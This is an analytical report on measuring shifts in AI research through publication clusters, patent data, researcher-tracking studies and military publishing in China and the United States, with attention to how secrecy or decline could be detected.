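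Bascur and colleagues found that clusters matched disease topics best and place topics worst, with information science among the bottom four of 14 categories. A paper can have many topics but usually belongs to only one cluster, so a study of an invasive beetle may be grouped with other beetle papers, leaving invasive biology without a cluster of its own. The ranking was much the same whether the clusters were based on citations or text. CSET's combination of the two may therefore make clusters more coherent without making them match the topics an analyst has in mind. The study covers only biomedicine, so it doesn't show how well clusters would match AI topics, but "military uses of computer vision" cuts across techniques much as invasive biology cuts across species.

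### Why the map is poor at showing decline

CSET designed the forecasts to find growth. Klavans and colleagues say they have no indicators that predict when a cluster will start to decline, and that they know little about why researchers leave one. In the forecasts by Rahkovsky and colleagues, every cluster that fell short of extreme growth counted as "typical", whether it was growing slowly or collapsing. Clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the past 12 months got no forecast, so one that emptied quickly would have dropped out of the forecasts.

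Decline is also very common. Klavans and colleagues looked at 10,663 clusters whose share of the world's papers was at its highest in 2011. Only 31 per cent reached a new high in 2012. More than half of all clusters had peaked over five years earlier. Often the researchers have moved on to a better topic. After a practical way to make graphene became known in 2004, many physicists and chemists switched to it from related subjects such as carbon nanotubes, and several of the clusters they left began to shrink. An analyst watching only the nanotube clusters would have seen researchers leaving, even though secrecy was not the cause.

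A single laboratory's work is hard to detect in a cluster. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* makes this point about medical clusters, where growth reflects the interest of many institutions. Suppose a cluster gains 300 papers a year and one laboratory writes 12 of them. If the laboratory stops publishing, the cluster's output falls by 4 per cent, a drop that a late database update could easily cause. If other researchers become interested in the subject at the same time, output may not fall at all.

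CSET adds to the difficulty by assigning each new paper to an existing cluster between redraws, so no cluster can form, split or disappear. A cluster can therefore keep growing by absorbing papers on a new subject while work on its original subject dwindles. Klavans and colleagues may have seen a related effect in a map based on papers up to 2012. The proportion of clusters with exceptional growth dropped sharply around the time they built it. One of their explanations is that later papers went mainly to the larger clusters, which kept small ones from growing.

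Redrawing the map creates a different problem, because CSET recalculates everything from scratch and the clusters of December 2025 do not correspond one to one with the earlier ones. Cluster numbers change too, as they did in August 2021. The map had about 127,000 clusters in the 2021 study and about 86,000 in 2024, and it has about 91,000 now, but these totals don't track the amount of research. Someone who noted the size of a cluster in November 2025 and looked up its nearest equivalent in January 2026 could easily find a third fewer papers.

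The Observatory therefore says that clusters cannot be tracked over time, although a user can sort the papers in a current cluster by year of publication. Klavans and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, starting each year's run of the algorithm from the previous year's assignments so that clusters keep their identity, but CSET has not adopted it.

### Using the map, and what to add to it

The map works best for finding active subjects and the people and institutions working on them. ETO used it to pick out two AI clusters that had recently grown very fast and were forecast to keep growing, one on vision-language models for controlling robots and the other on AI agents in space exploration. Klavans and colleagues listed the ten clusters in AI and related work that they expected to grow most after 2018. Chinese institutions were the largest publishers in five of these clusters and American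 companies in four.

Clusters can also reveal differences that don't show up in national totals. In the study by Rahkovsky and colleagues, 39 per cent of American papers in AI clusters were in clusters forecast to have extreme growth, against 36 per cent of Chinese papers. Individual clusters could differ much more. Authors in China took part in 58 per cent of the papers in a cluster on object detection and 1 per cent in a cluster on bias and fairness. Chinese researchers were probably working on other things, since China's main science funding agency was the only one of the six in the study that didn't give fairness research above-average support. There is no reason to think China was hiding its work on the subject.

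An analyst looking for decline has to fix the group in advance and follow it outside the map, though the map can help to choose it. For example, an analyst watching research on coordinating drone swarms can use the clusters to find relevant papers and institutions. A specialist can then remove papers that don't belong and add relevant ones that the clusters missed. The analyst saves the list of papers, their authors and the institutions they named, and keeps it unchanged even if CSET changes the clusters.

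The next step is to count all the papers these authors publish in later years, on any subject. If they wrote 200 papers in the first year, 120 on swarms, and three years later they write 190 with only 30 on swarms, they have changed subject. If the total has fallen to 90, many have stopped publishing or the database has lost their papers. The cluster page would not show either case clearly, because papers by newcomers might have replaced the missing ones.

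Some of the fall will come from students who finish their degrees and leave research, because no new students are added to a fixed list to replace them. The analyst therefore needs a comparison group of similar authors in another subject or country, chosen in the same year and by the same rules. Both groups must come from the same release of the database, so that a change in coverage, like the loss of CNKI, isn't mistaken for a withdrawal.

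## What do AI patents add?

Companies often patent work they don't describe in papers, so patents can show some of the work that a paper count misses. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention publicly in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it. If a company's engineers stop writing papers, an analyst may still find their names and methods in its patents.

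### Applications, grants and families

A patent office grants an application only if an examiner decides that the invention is new and not obvious. Applications show activity sooner than grants, but they include many ideas that examiners later reject or applicants abandon. The Chinese and American offices normally publish an application 18 months after the priority date. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) not to publish before grant. If the applicant then abandons the application, outsiders never see it.

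Grants take longer, and their number depends partly on how fast examiners work. The average wait for an examiner's first response rose from 19.9 months in 2024 to 22.6 months in 2025, according to Sughrue's *USPTO update eleven months into the new administration* (2025), a law firm's summary of official data. In April 2026 the USPTO had 776,995 unexamined applications, down from 837,928 in January 2025. As examiners clear this backlog, American grants could rise even if companies invent no more than before.

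Suppose an American company files for a patent in the United States in 2025 and for the same invention in China in 2026. The Chinese office grants its patent in 2027 and the American office in 2028. The national totals depend on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applications at each office | 1 in 2026 | 1 in 2025 |
| Grants at each office | 1 in 2027 | 1 in 2028 |
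| Families, by office of first grant | 1 in 2027 | 0 |
| Families, by owner's headquarters and priority date | 0 | 1 in 2025 |

Stanford HAI assigns each patent family to the office that first granted it, so the AI Index's Chinese total can include American inventions. The priority date is the best date for finding out when a group changed course because it is closest to the work, but counts by priority date always look low for the latest years. In December 2026, an analyst would see few applications with a priority date after June 2025, so an apparent fall in late 2025 would not yet be evidence of a real decline.

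### How far ahead is China?

Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for 74.2 per cent. The United States accounted for 12.1 per cent, down from 42.8 per cent in 2015. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) gives the Chinese total as 97,206, but the AI Index's chart shows 97,990. The national figures in the chart add up to slightly more than the world total, perhaps because they still contain some duplicates.

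Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the American office granted 48,197. The Chinese figure alone is about 50% higher than the AI Index's worldwide total for that year.

Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of AI, since Fang and colleagues classify about a fifth of all patents in both countries as AI. They also count every grant at each office. If a Japanese company patents an invention in Japan and then in the United States, they include the second patent in the American total, while the AI Index counts the invention only under Japan. The AI Index's rule reduces the American total most, because many foreign companies file there. From 2009 to 2019, domestic applicants filed 48 per cent of applications at the US office and 90 per cent at the Chinese one, according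 to CSET's *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*. China's lead is about six to one in the AI Index and less than four to one in Fang and colleagues' study.

China's lead in AI patents is also about as large as its lead in patents generally. In 2023 the Chinese office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the American office and 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds. The AI totals may therefore reflect China's overall volume of patenting more than any special effort in AI.

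### How the study identifies AI patents

Neither office has an official category for AI. USPTO researchers labelled patents by hand in eight subfields, such as vision, speech and machine learning, and trained a model to recognise similar patents. According to Fang and colleagues, 40.5 per cent of the patents the model selected were about AI, and it found only 37.5 per cent of the AI patents.

Fang and colleagues used the same labels, about 12,000, to train PatentSBERTa, a newer language model that specialises in patent texts. They kept a fifth of the labelled patents for testing. On these, 97.0 per cent of the model's selections were correct, and it found 91.3 per cent of the AI patents. They dropped one subfield, evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples.

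The model is probably less accurate on the full set of 13 million patents. In the test, about one patent in five belonged to the subfield in question, and the model wrongly selected about 0.7 per cent of the others. If only 200 of 10,000 patents were about speech and the error rates stayed the same, the model would find about 183 of them and wrongly add about 70 others, so only 72 per cent of its selections would be correct.

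The researchers had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test the model on, so they checked whether the Chinese patents it selected were close to American AI patents in their citations and vocabulary. The selected patents were much closer than other Chinese patents were. This is good evidence that the model works on Chinese patents, but it doesn't give an error rate.

The study also found that American patents on natural language processing rose to 7,930 in 2020 and then fell moderately, just as language models were becoming valuable. This decline is weak evidence that companies had begun to hide their work, because American patent grants fell in other subjects too, and companies probably filed most of the patents granted from 2021 to 2023 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

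### Who holds the patents

IBM holds the most American AI patents in all seven subfields, and Microsoft is second in all but vision. Five of the ten largest holders overall are Japanese or Korean companies, including Canon and Samsung. In China, Tencent and Baidu lead, followed by Huawei and State Grid, the state-owned electricity network, and five of the top ten holders there are universities.

An analyst looking for redirected research may therefore learn more from Chinese patents than from American ones. If a Chinese university moves a group to secret work, the group's papers and patents may both decline. An American university is less likely to have enough AI patents for a decline to show. American AI patents are also concentrated among a few holders. When this concentration peaked in the mid-2010s, the top 1 per cent of holders had just over half of each year's AI patents, so a change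 of filing policy at a few companies could shift the national total.

### Do subsidies inflate the Chinese figures?

Chinese authorities have subsidised patents and set targets for their number. Critics argue that this rewards companies and universities for patenting inventions of little value.

Some figures are consistent with that view. Applicants file fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese patent applications abroad, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter. Because foreign protection costs money, owners usually seek it for inventions they value, but a company that sells only in China has little reason to file abroad. Stanford HAI also finds that, among AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, American ones received 51.9 per cent of forward citations (citations from later patents) and Chinese ones 29.8 per cent.

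American patents are older on average, so they have had more time to collect citations. But even at the same age, ten years after publication, 19 per cent of American AI patent families have no citations, compared with 44 per cent of Chinese ones. Quality may not explain all of this gap either. Patents mostly cite others from the same country, and US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, which makes American citation lists longer.

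Fang and colleagues estimated the value of patents from how much a company's shares rose, relative to the market, around the date of a patent grant. If a company worth $10 billion gains an extra 0.1 per cent, the patent is worth roughly $10 million, before corrections for chance movements and for what investors already expected. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in every subfield.

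This is evidence that investors see value in Chinese AI patents, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The study compares them with other Chinese patents, which subsidies may have inflated too. The same percentage gain is also worth more dollars at a larger company, so some of the premium may reflect which companies file AI patents. The method cannot value patents held by universities or unlisted companies such as Huawei, but SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford summary of the study, says the premium extends to university patents.

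For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues use citations instead. They divide each group's share of citations by its share of patents, then scale the results to sum to 1. Private Chinese companies score 0.467 for citing other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for research institutions. They add the last two to get 0.533 and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on one another's.

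That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. If private companies had no preference, each of the three groups would score 0.333, and the two state groups together would score 0.667. The actual scores show that private companies favour private patents. But they cite state-owned companies' patents almost as often as those companies' share of patents would predict, so those patents have some value. Subsidies could still be paying for many weak patents alongside the useful ones.

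Subsidies also matter to an analyst looking for withdrawn work. In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and to phase out those for granted patents by 2025. Applicants who had filed mainly for the money would have had reason to stop, so the patent count could fall without any loss of research.

### Who cites whom across the border

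Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than other American patents do. The researchers conclude that Chinese AI inventors depend more on American knowledge than the other way round, and they see little sign that the two countries' technologies are separating. Stanford HAI seems to find the opposite, reporting that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less.

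The two results may be compatible, because Fang and colleagues adjust for the number of patents available to cite and for how often each country cites its own. Suppose 1,000 American patents make 30 citations each, 5 per cent of them to China, while 4,000 Chinese patents make three citations each, 10 per cent of them to the United States. The American patents then cite Chinese ones 1,500 times, while the Chinese patents cite American ones only 1,200 times, even though the share of citations going to the other country is twice as high for the Chinese patents. The adjusted rate is therefore a better guide than the raw total to whether Chinese inventors have stopped using American work.

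An analyst can find related patents using CSET's patent clusters, which number about 116,000 according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset*. CSET forms them much as it forms research clusters, but it groups patent families and also compares the descriptions of their classification codes. It doesn't set aside recent patents before forming the clusters, so new inventions can influence the boundaries. For each cluster, CSET lists the inventors and owners with the most patent families. Like the research clusters, the patent clusters can't be tracked over time.

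### How a state keeps a patent out of the record

In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to suppress a patent application, even one from a private inventor. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office screen new applications and refer sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2025). While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An order lasts for a year, but the government can renew it.

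New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024, according to the official counts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy sponsored 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113. The office lifted 40 orders that year, leaving 6,471 in force. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, puts the number in force at 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

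Even so, the orders affect very few applications. The USPTO received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before, according to congressional testimony by its director, Squires (2026). The orders issued in 2024 amount to about one for every 1,300 new applications. Even if all of them had concerned AI, they would equal less than 1 per cent of the American AI patents that Fang and colleagues count for 2023. A loss that small would not be visible in a national total, though it might be in the count for a narrow subfield with 50 patents a year.

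The official counts don't show which technologies the orders cover. The government hasn't released its current criteria either, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most orders apply to inventions that had government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Private inventors received 25 orders in 2023 and none in 2024.

China screens patent applications for secrets in two main ways. Anyone who wants to patent abroad an invention made in China must first submit it to the Chinese patent office for a confidentiality review, or lose the right to a Chinese patent on it. The patent office also checks domestic applications and sends any that affect national defence and need to stay secret to a separate National Defence Patent Office, which can grant a national defence patent. This patent gives the owner legal protection, but the defence office announces it only in a bulletin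 with restricted circulation. Ordinary patent databases don't include it unless the authorities later declassify it and convert it into an ordinary patent.

An American patent application under a secrecy order cannot become a patent until the order ends. Chinese inventors on secret projects, however, can keep receiving defence patents, and perhaps professional credit for them, while nothing appears in their public records.

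### What wartime secrecy did to later patents

The economist Daniel Gross examined a much larger use of secrecy orders in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the USPTO issued orders on more than 11,000 applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. At the 2024 rate, issuing that many would take about 30 years. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

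Gross found that the orders were effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected subjects, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them.

Because of the delay, an analyst counting grants in 1944 would have missed many radar inventions. An analyst counting by filing date in 1950 would have found many of them, because an application keeps its original date when the patent office lifts a secrecy order. Most of the gap would have closed, but years too late to serve as a warning. A low count in 1955, however, could still have been an effect of the wartime orders, even though the secrecy had ended a decade earlier.

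### Why a company may choose a trade secret

A company can also protect an invention by keeping it secret. A trade secret needs no application and has no fixed end date, but the owner must take reasonable steps to protect its secrecy. It is weaker than a patent in one respect, because the owner cannot stop a competitor from using the same invention if the competitor discovered it independently.

Whether a company patents an invention or keeps it secret depends largely on what competitors can see. They can buy a camera with a new vision chip and take it apart, so secrecy offers little protection and a patent makes sense. But a method for training a language model with less memory stays inside the company's data centre. A patent would reveal the method to competitors, and the company might never be able to prove that they were using it. Training methods also change quickly, and one may be obsolete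 before an examiner reads the application.

This may help explain why some leading AI companies barely feature in patent rankings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten largest holders of American patents in any subfield that Fang and colleagues rank, while Xerox and Ricoh make the American list for vision. DeepSeek is missing from the Chinese lists. The comparison is unfair to young companies because the American data cover 1976 to 2023. Still, an analyst who used these rankings to find the developers of the most advanced language models would miss several.

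A company can also switch from patents to trade secrets as its work becomes more valuable, just as it may withhold papers. Suppose it files 40 patents a year on training methods and 60 on devices, then stops patenting the training methods. Its total falls by 40 per cent, although it may have hired more people to work on training. If it patents devices as before, commercial secrecy is a likely explanation, because competitors can inspect its devices but not its training methods, whereas a state secrecy order could hide either.

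## How are AI researchers counted and followed?

Analysts also follow the people who write AI papers, because a group's paper count can stay the same when newcomers replace missing authors. To identify these people from a list of papers, analysts have to work out which papers belong to the same person, find out where that person has studied and worked, and decide which country to count them under.

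### Telling authors apart

Databases sometimes merge several people's papers under one record or split one person's papers across several. Merges are common with Chinese names, because many people share them and writing them in the Latin alphabet removes the characters that would tell them apart. *The myth of the academic superstar* finds that most of the apparently very highly cited academics it examines are several people with the same name, in some cases hundreds. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) describes a May 2026 report from a user of the OpenAlex catalogue about a record that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher.

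*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) measured how often the two databases split one researcher across several identifiers or merge several researchers under one. The study sampled 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe, used a language model with web search to establish who had written what, and compared the results with the databases. OpenAlex had split 87 of the Chinese researchers and 54 of the Americans. In Clarivate's database, 40 identifiers in the Chinese sample belonged to more than one person, compared with five in the American sample.

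These rates are probably too high for researchers in general, since Zhao and Chen deliberately included names that appeared with more than one email address. The Chinese sample also had more of these difficult cases, which exaggerates the gap between the countries. OpenAlex did better in information science and electronics, where it found over 90 per cent of the researchers' papers. But when Zhao and Chen checked 463 papers in detail, OpenAlex had the wrong publication year for 162 of them. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out when an author stopped publishing.

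Affiliations can also be wrong. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how the catalogue's staff checked 192 organisations on government watch lists, such as lists of foreign military suppliers. Of about 2.5 million affiliation texts linked to these organisations, they found 6,191 that were linked to the wrong organisation. In one case, the software had linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese entity under US export restrictions because their names were nearly identical. Only a quarter of one per cent of the texts were wrong, but genuine moves from civilian to military institutes may be just as rare, so an analyst looking for them could find as many errors as moves.

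### Careers and countries

The talent studies avoid most of these problems by using CVs. For the 2019 edition of the Global AI Talent Tracker, researchers looked up each author on LinkedIn and on personal and university websites, which takes too long for thousands of people. Carnegie China's 2026 edition instead used OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the results. Each OpenReview profile belongs to one person, so shared names cause less confusion, but a profile may be incomplete or out of date if its owner doesn't maintain it.

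Even when a researcher's full CV is available, the country they are assigned to depends on the counting rule. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from California who works at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts as Chinese by first degree or workplace, but as American by the employer's headquarters. First degree is also an imperfect guide to nationality, since a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American under that rule.

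### The 2025 authors

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers for its 2025 meeting, with 25,677 authors. Carnegie China traced the careers of 10,280 of them, a figure reported in a November 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng. More of them worked in China than in the United States, a reversal of the position three years earlier. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place:

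| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

Almost everyone in the sample who works in China also took a first degree there. The rise in China's share therefore came in about equal parts from Chinese universities producing more of the authors and from more of their graduates staying. If only 57 per cent had stayed, as in 2022, China's share in 2025 would have been about a third.

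The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". These figures appear to cover moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year, because they are close to the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there.

### Is the new sample comparable with the old one?

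Carnegie China says it kept the earlier method, but the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. If the 2025 edition includes only authors with complete OpenReview profiles, they may not be typical. Authors in China might be more or less likely than authors in America to fill in their profiles.

China's share rose by more than 13 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Even a random sample of 675 people, the size used in 2019, would normally come within about six points of the true share, allowing for co-authors who work in the same place.

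Uneven coverage could matter more. China's true share could have stayed at 27 per cent only if Carnegie China traced 60 per cent of authors in China and 33 per cent of everyone else, which seems unlikely. But the two countries would be level if it traced 44 per cent of authors in China and 37 per cent of those in the United States. The study is therefore strong evidence that China's share has grown a lot, but weaker evidence that China is now ahead.

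Some independent evidence supports the growth. The Economist found that half of the 2025 authors had started their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. This is a little lower than Carnegie China's 57 per cent, and the difference could reflect a different definition or a sample with too many Chinese graduates.

The 2022 starting figures are also uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), another Carnegie publication, gives the shares as 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China. With those figures, the American share fell by eight points instead of twelve.

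A country's share of authors can also fall without researchers leaving. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Over the same period, the share of authors working at American institutions fell from 59 to 34 per cent, but their number grew from roughly 3,200 to 8,800, if the samples are representative.

### How many AI researchers does China have?

Estimates of the total number of AI researchers vary more than the conference shares do. Digital Science's 2025 report gives China 30,000 AI researchers, the European Union 20,000 and the United States 10,000, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. The UNIDO and Dongbi report from the same month puts China at 52,000. By November 2026, the ifeng article was citing Digital Science figures of 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

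These counts come from publication data, not a census of people employed in AI, so they depend on how many years the analyst includes and how many papers a person must have written. Suppose 10,000 people publish AI papers each year, including 3,000 newcomers who replace people who have stopped. A one-year count gives 10,000 researchers, while a five-year count gives 22,000. Requiring at least two papers would lower both counts, and splitting one person's papers across several author records would raise them.

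Differences like these probably explain most of the gap between 30,000 and 52,000. The later Digital Science figure does little to confirm Dongbi's, because Digital Science's own total had risen by 70 per cent in little more than a year. Some of that rise may be real growth, but the data or the meaning of "active" probably changed too.

The lower estimates seem narrow when compared with the NeurIPS figures. About 8,800 authors at that one conference worked in the United States, nearly as many as the 10,000 AI researchers Digital Science counted in the whole country. Many American researchers never publish at NeurIPS, so Digital Science's count must leave out many people, perhaps those with only a few papers.

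### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Talent studies can also start from a single company, such as China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed investors in American technology in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found OpenAlex profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

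Of those 201, 111 had named only Chinese institutions and 49 had named an American one at some point. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can train leading AI researchers without sending them abroad. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, they extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had been only at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier. But the share of authors with no usable affiliation rose from about 10 to 24 per cent, so the group has become harder to describe.

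The American affiliations look doubtful. They include a children's hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. Merged records are a more likely explanation for much of this list, although some DeepSeek staff may have worked in medicine. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, which is also odd for a Chinese company's papers. Of the 49 people with American experience, 31 had only one year of it, which is what one misattributed paper would produce.

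If so, the study overstates how many DeepSeek researchers spent time in America, and the share trained entirely in China could be higher than it reports. The study could also err in the other direction, because OpenAlex records where people publish, not where they study. It would miss someone who took a master's degree in London without writing a paper there. The main conclusion probably holds, but the exact percentages and detailed career paths are less reliable.

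Not everyone credited on an AI company's paper is a researcher. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model names 197 people, of whom 30 worked on data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. If the company stopped crediting these staff, its author count would fall by about a quarter even if nobody had left.

### Following the same people

Sheehan and Zhuang instead went back to the 675 authors in the 2019 sample. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were studying or working at institutions headquartered in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. For a group of this size, the margin of error on that 87 per cent runs from about 79 to 92 per cent.

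This does not contradict the rapid rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors, because the two results concern different people. Most of those already in America stayed, while a growing number of younger researchers never left China. A new sample each year would not have shown this on its own, because most 2025 authors were not among the 2019 authors.

Sheehan and Zhuang also located all 100 people. They looked for current jobs rather than recent papers, so an engineer who had joined Google and stopped publishing would still count as found. We can't infer anything from their result about secret work in China, because everyone in the group started at an American institution. But researchers could use the same method to follow people who worked in China in 2022.

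### Who can be seen to fall silent?

All the talent studies begin with people who publish. A researcher's absence from the next NeurIPS sample looks the same whether they
joined a classified programme, an unpublished company project or a bank, had a paper rejected, or stayed away because of a dispute like the one over sanctions at NeurIPS 2026.

A fresh sample cannot show these departures, because it contains no record of who is missing. About 10,400 of the 2025 authors worked in China. If 500 of them had moved to secret work and newcomers had taken their places, China's share would have been the same. Even with no replacements, it would have fallen by only about one percentage point. A fixed group keeps the missing people on the list, and CVs can help to explain why they are missing:

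| What the researcher does | Fresh sample each year | Fixed group, papers only | Fixed group, papers and CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves abroad and still publishes | Counted in the new country, if sampled | Seen to move | Seen to move |
| Joins a company project that publishes nothing | Absent | Falls silent | Probably found at the company |
| Joins a secret state project | Absent | Falls silent | No current job found, or an old one still listed |
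| Leaves research | Absent | Falls silent | Probably found in another job |

Analysts can see which researchers have stopped publishing only if they follow a fixed group. Even when they use CVs, an outdated web page can hide a move. A fixed group also becomes less representative as it ages, so analysts also need fresh samples to see who is entering the field.

Name errors do the most harm when a study follows a fixed group of researchers. If a researcher with a common name stops publishing, a record that merges them with namesakes may keep gaining papers and hide the fact that they stopped. A split record can make a researcher who is still publishing openly seem to have stopped. For example, if the state moves a researcher to a new institute to work on a new subject, their co-authors, affiliation and topics may all change at once. OpenAlex uses these to match names, so it could assign the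 later papers to a new author record, and one person would seem to have vanished and another to have appeared.

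## What does the open record show about military AI research?

An analyst can notice that researchers have stopped publishing only if they published before, and people who work for armed forces publish a lot. From 2010 to 2019, authors at Chinese military and police organisations wrote about 55,000 AI papers, according to *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021). Nearly all came from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

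Outsiders could easily miss this work, because 93 per cent of the papers were only in CNKI, the Chinese database that CSET's corpus no longer includes. CSET also looked at two PLA bodies, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department. In 2020, about 24 per cent of their authors' CNKI papers were on AI, but CSET found none of their AI papers from 2010 to 2020 outside CNKI.

The number of papers the security forces published on all subjects fell by about 3 per cent a year from 2017 to 2019, while the number on AI rose by 18 per cent a year. The overall fall may not be real, because the count of all papers worldwide in the same databases also fell by almost 2 per cent a year. CSET searched the databases in October 2020, and much of the fall is probably due to papers that had not yet been added. Missing papers can't explain the growth in AI papers, since they would make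 it look smaller.

Each force's research subjects fit what it does. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, published on missile guidance and target recognition. The Navy published on radar signals and underwater vehicles. The paramilitary People's Armed Police wrote about messages hidden in images.

### Why armed forces publish

ASPI notes that performance reviews, promotion and grants push researchers to publish in leading journals, and that Chinese researchers have received large personal bonuses for doing so. ASPI is describing researchers in general, but professors and doctoral students at the PLA's own universities probably face similar pressures.

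The PLA also wants its scientists to learn from foreign laboratories. Joske (2018) reports in *Picking flowers, making honey*, published by ASPI, that it sent more than 2,500 of them abroad between 2007 and 2017. Visiting scientists usually publish with their hosts, and the number of papers co-authored by PLA and foreign scientists rose from 95 in 2006 to several hundred a year a decade later.

Much defence research takes place at universities that also teach civilians and compete in international rankings. The best known are the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities under the ministry that oversees China's defence industry. Joske (2019) reports in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that they spend about half of their research money on defence and that more than 10,000 of their graduates join the defence sector each year. Militaries also have to reveal something about their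 work when they recruit outsiders. In 2020, for example, China's Rocket Force offered $1.1 million in a competition for university teams to develop image recognition for missile guidance.

Finally, many AI methods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Software that tracks a car in a video can also track a tank. Its developers can publish the method without disclosing the weapon that uses it, the sensor data or the system's failure rate.

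### Military research in the United States

The American armed services have their own laboratories, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, and scientists who work there list the laboratory as their affiliation. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, mostly pays universities and companies to do the work, so its role appears in a paper's acknowledgements. A search by affiliation alone would miss most DARPA projects.

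Papers by Defense Department researchers and papers funded by the department are both common. In CSET's trial with defence experts, papers by authors at Defense Department institutions turned up in 40 per cent of research clusters, across every discipline. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, looked at papers that acknowledged Defense Department support and had a Chinese partner. In more than 700 of them, just over half, the partner belonged to China's defence research and industrial base. The committee treats these papers as a security risk, but they also show that Pentagon-funded researchers publish openly, even with institutions linked to China's armed forces.

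Neither figure can be compared with the 55,000 Chinese papers to see which military publishes more on AI, because the American figures cover all subjects and the committee's sample includes only work with Chinese partners. The Chinese count also leaves out PLA-funded research written by civilians.

### What affiliations, funders and co-authors can tell an analyst

Author affiliations show which parts of an armed force work on a subject and which institutions help them. Murdick and colleagues found 106 papers by PLA Air Force authors in a cluster that deals largely with target recognition. Of these, 56 had co-authors from one of the Seven Sons, nearly always Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is known for its drone research.

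Funders are harder to interpret. Joske describes a paper that lists grants from the US Air Force and Navy and was written by University of Manchester scientists and a visiting student from a PLA university. An analyst would call it American military research based only on its funders, but Chinese military research based only on the student's affiliation. In another case, a Norwegian government grant for offshore wind research supported papers on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

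A military author is also weak evidence of a military capability. About 12 per cent of the Chinese security forces' AI papers had authors at hospitals or other medical organisations. Murdick and colleagues did not assess the papers' quality, so their total may include many student exercises.

Even excellent research may not lead to working equipment. ASPI attributes 48 per cent of the most cited papers on advanced aircraft engines to China, four times the American share, but also mentions reports that Chinese-made jet engines were unreliable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published from 2020 to 2022. Many of these writers worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. Some may have exaggerated the gap to win funding, but their concern suggests that a large number of papers doesn't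 necessarily mean a strong force.

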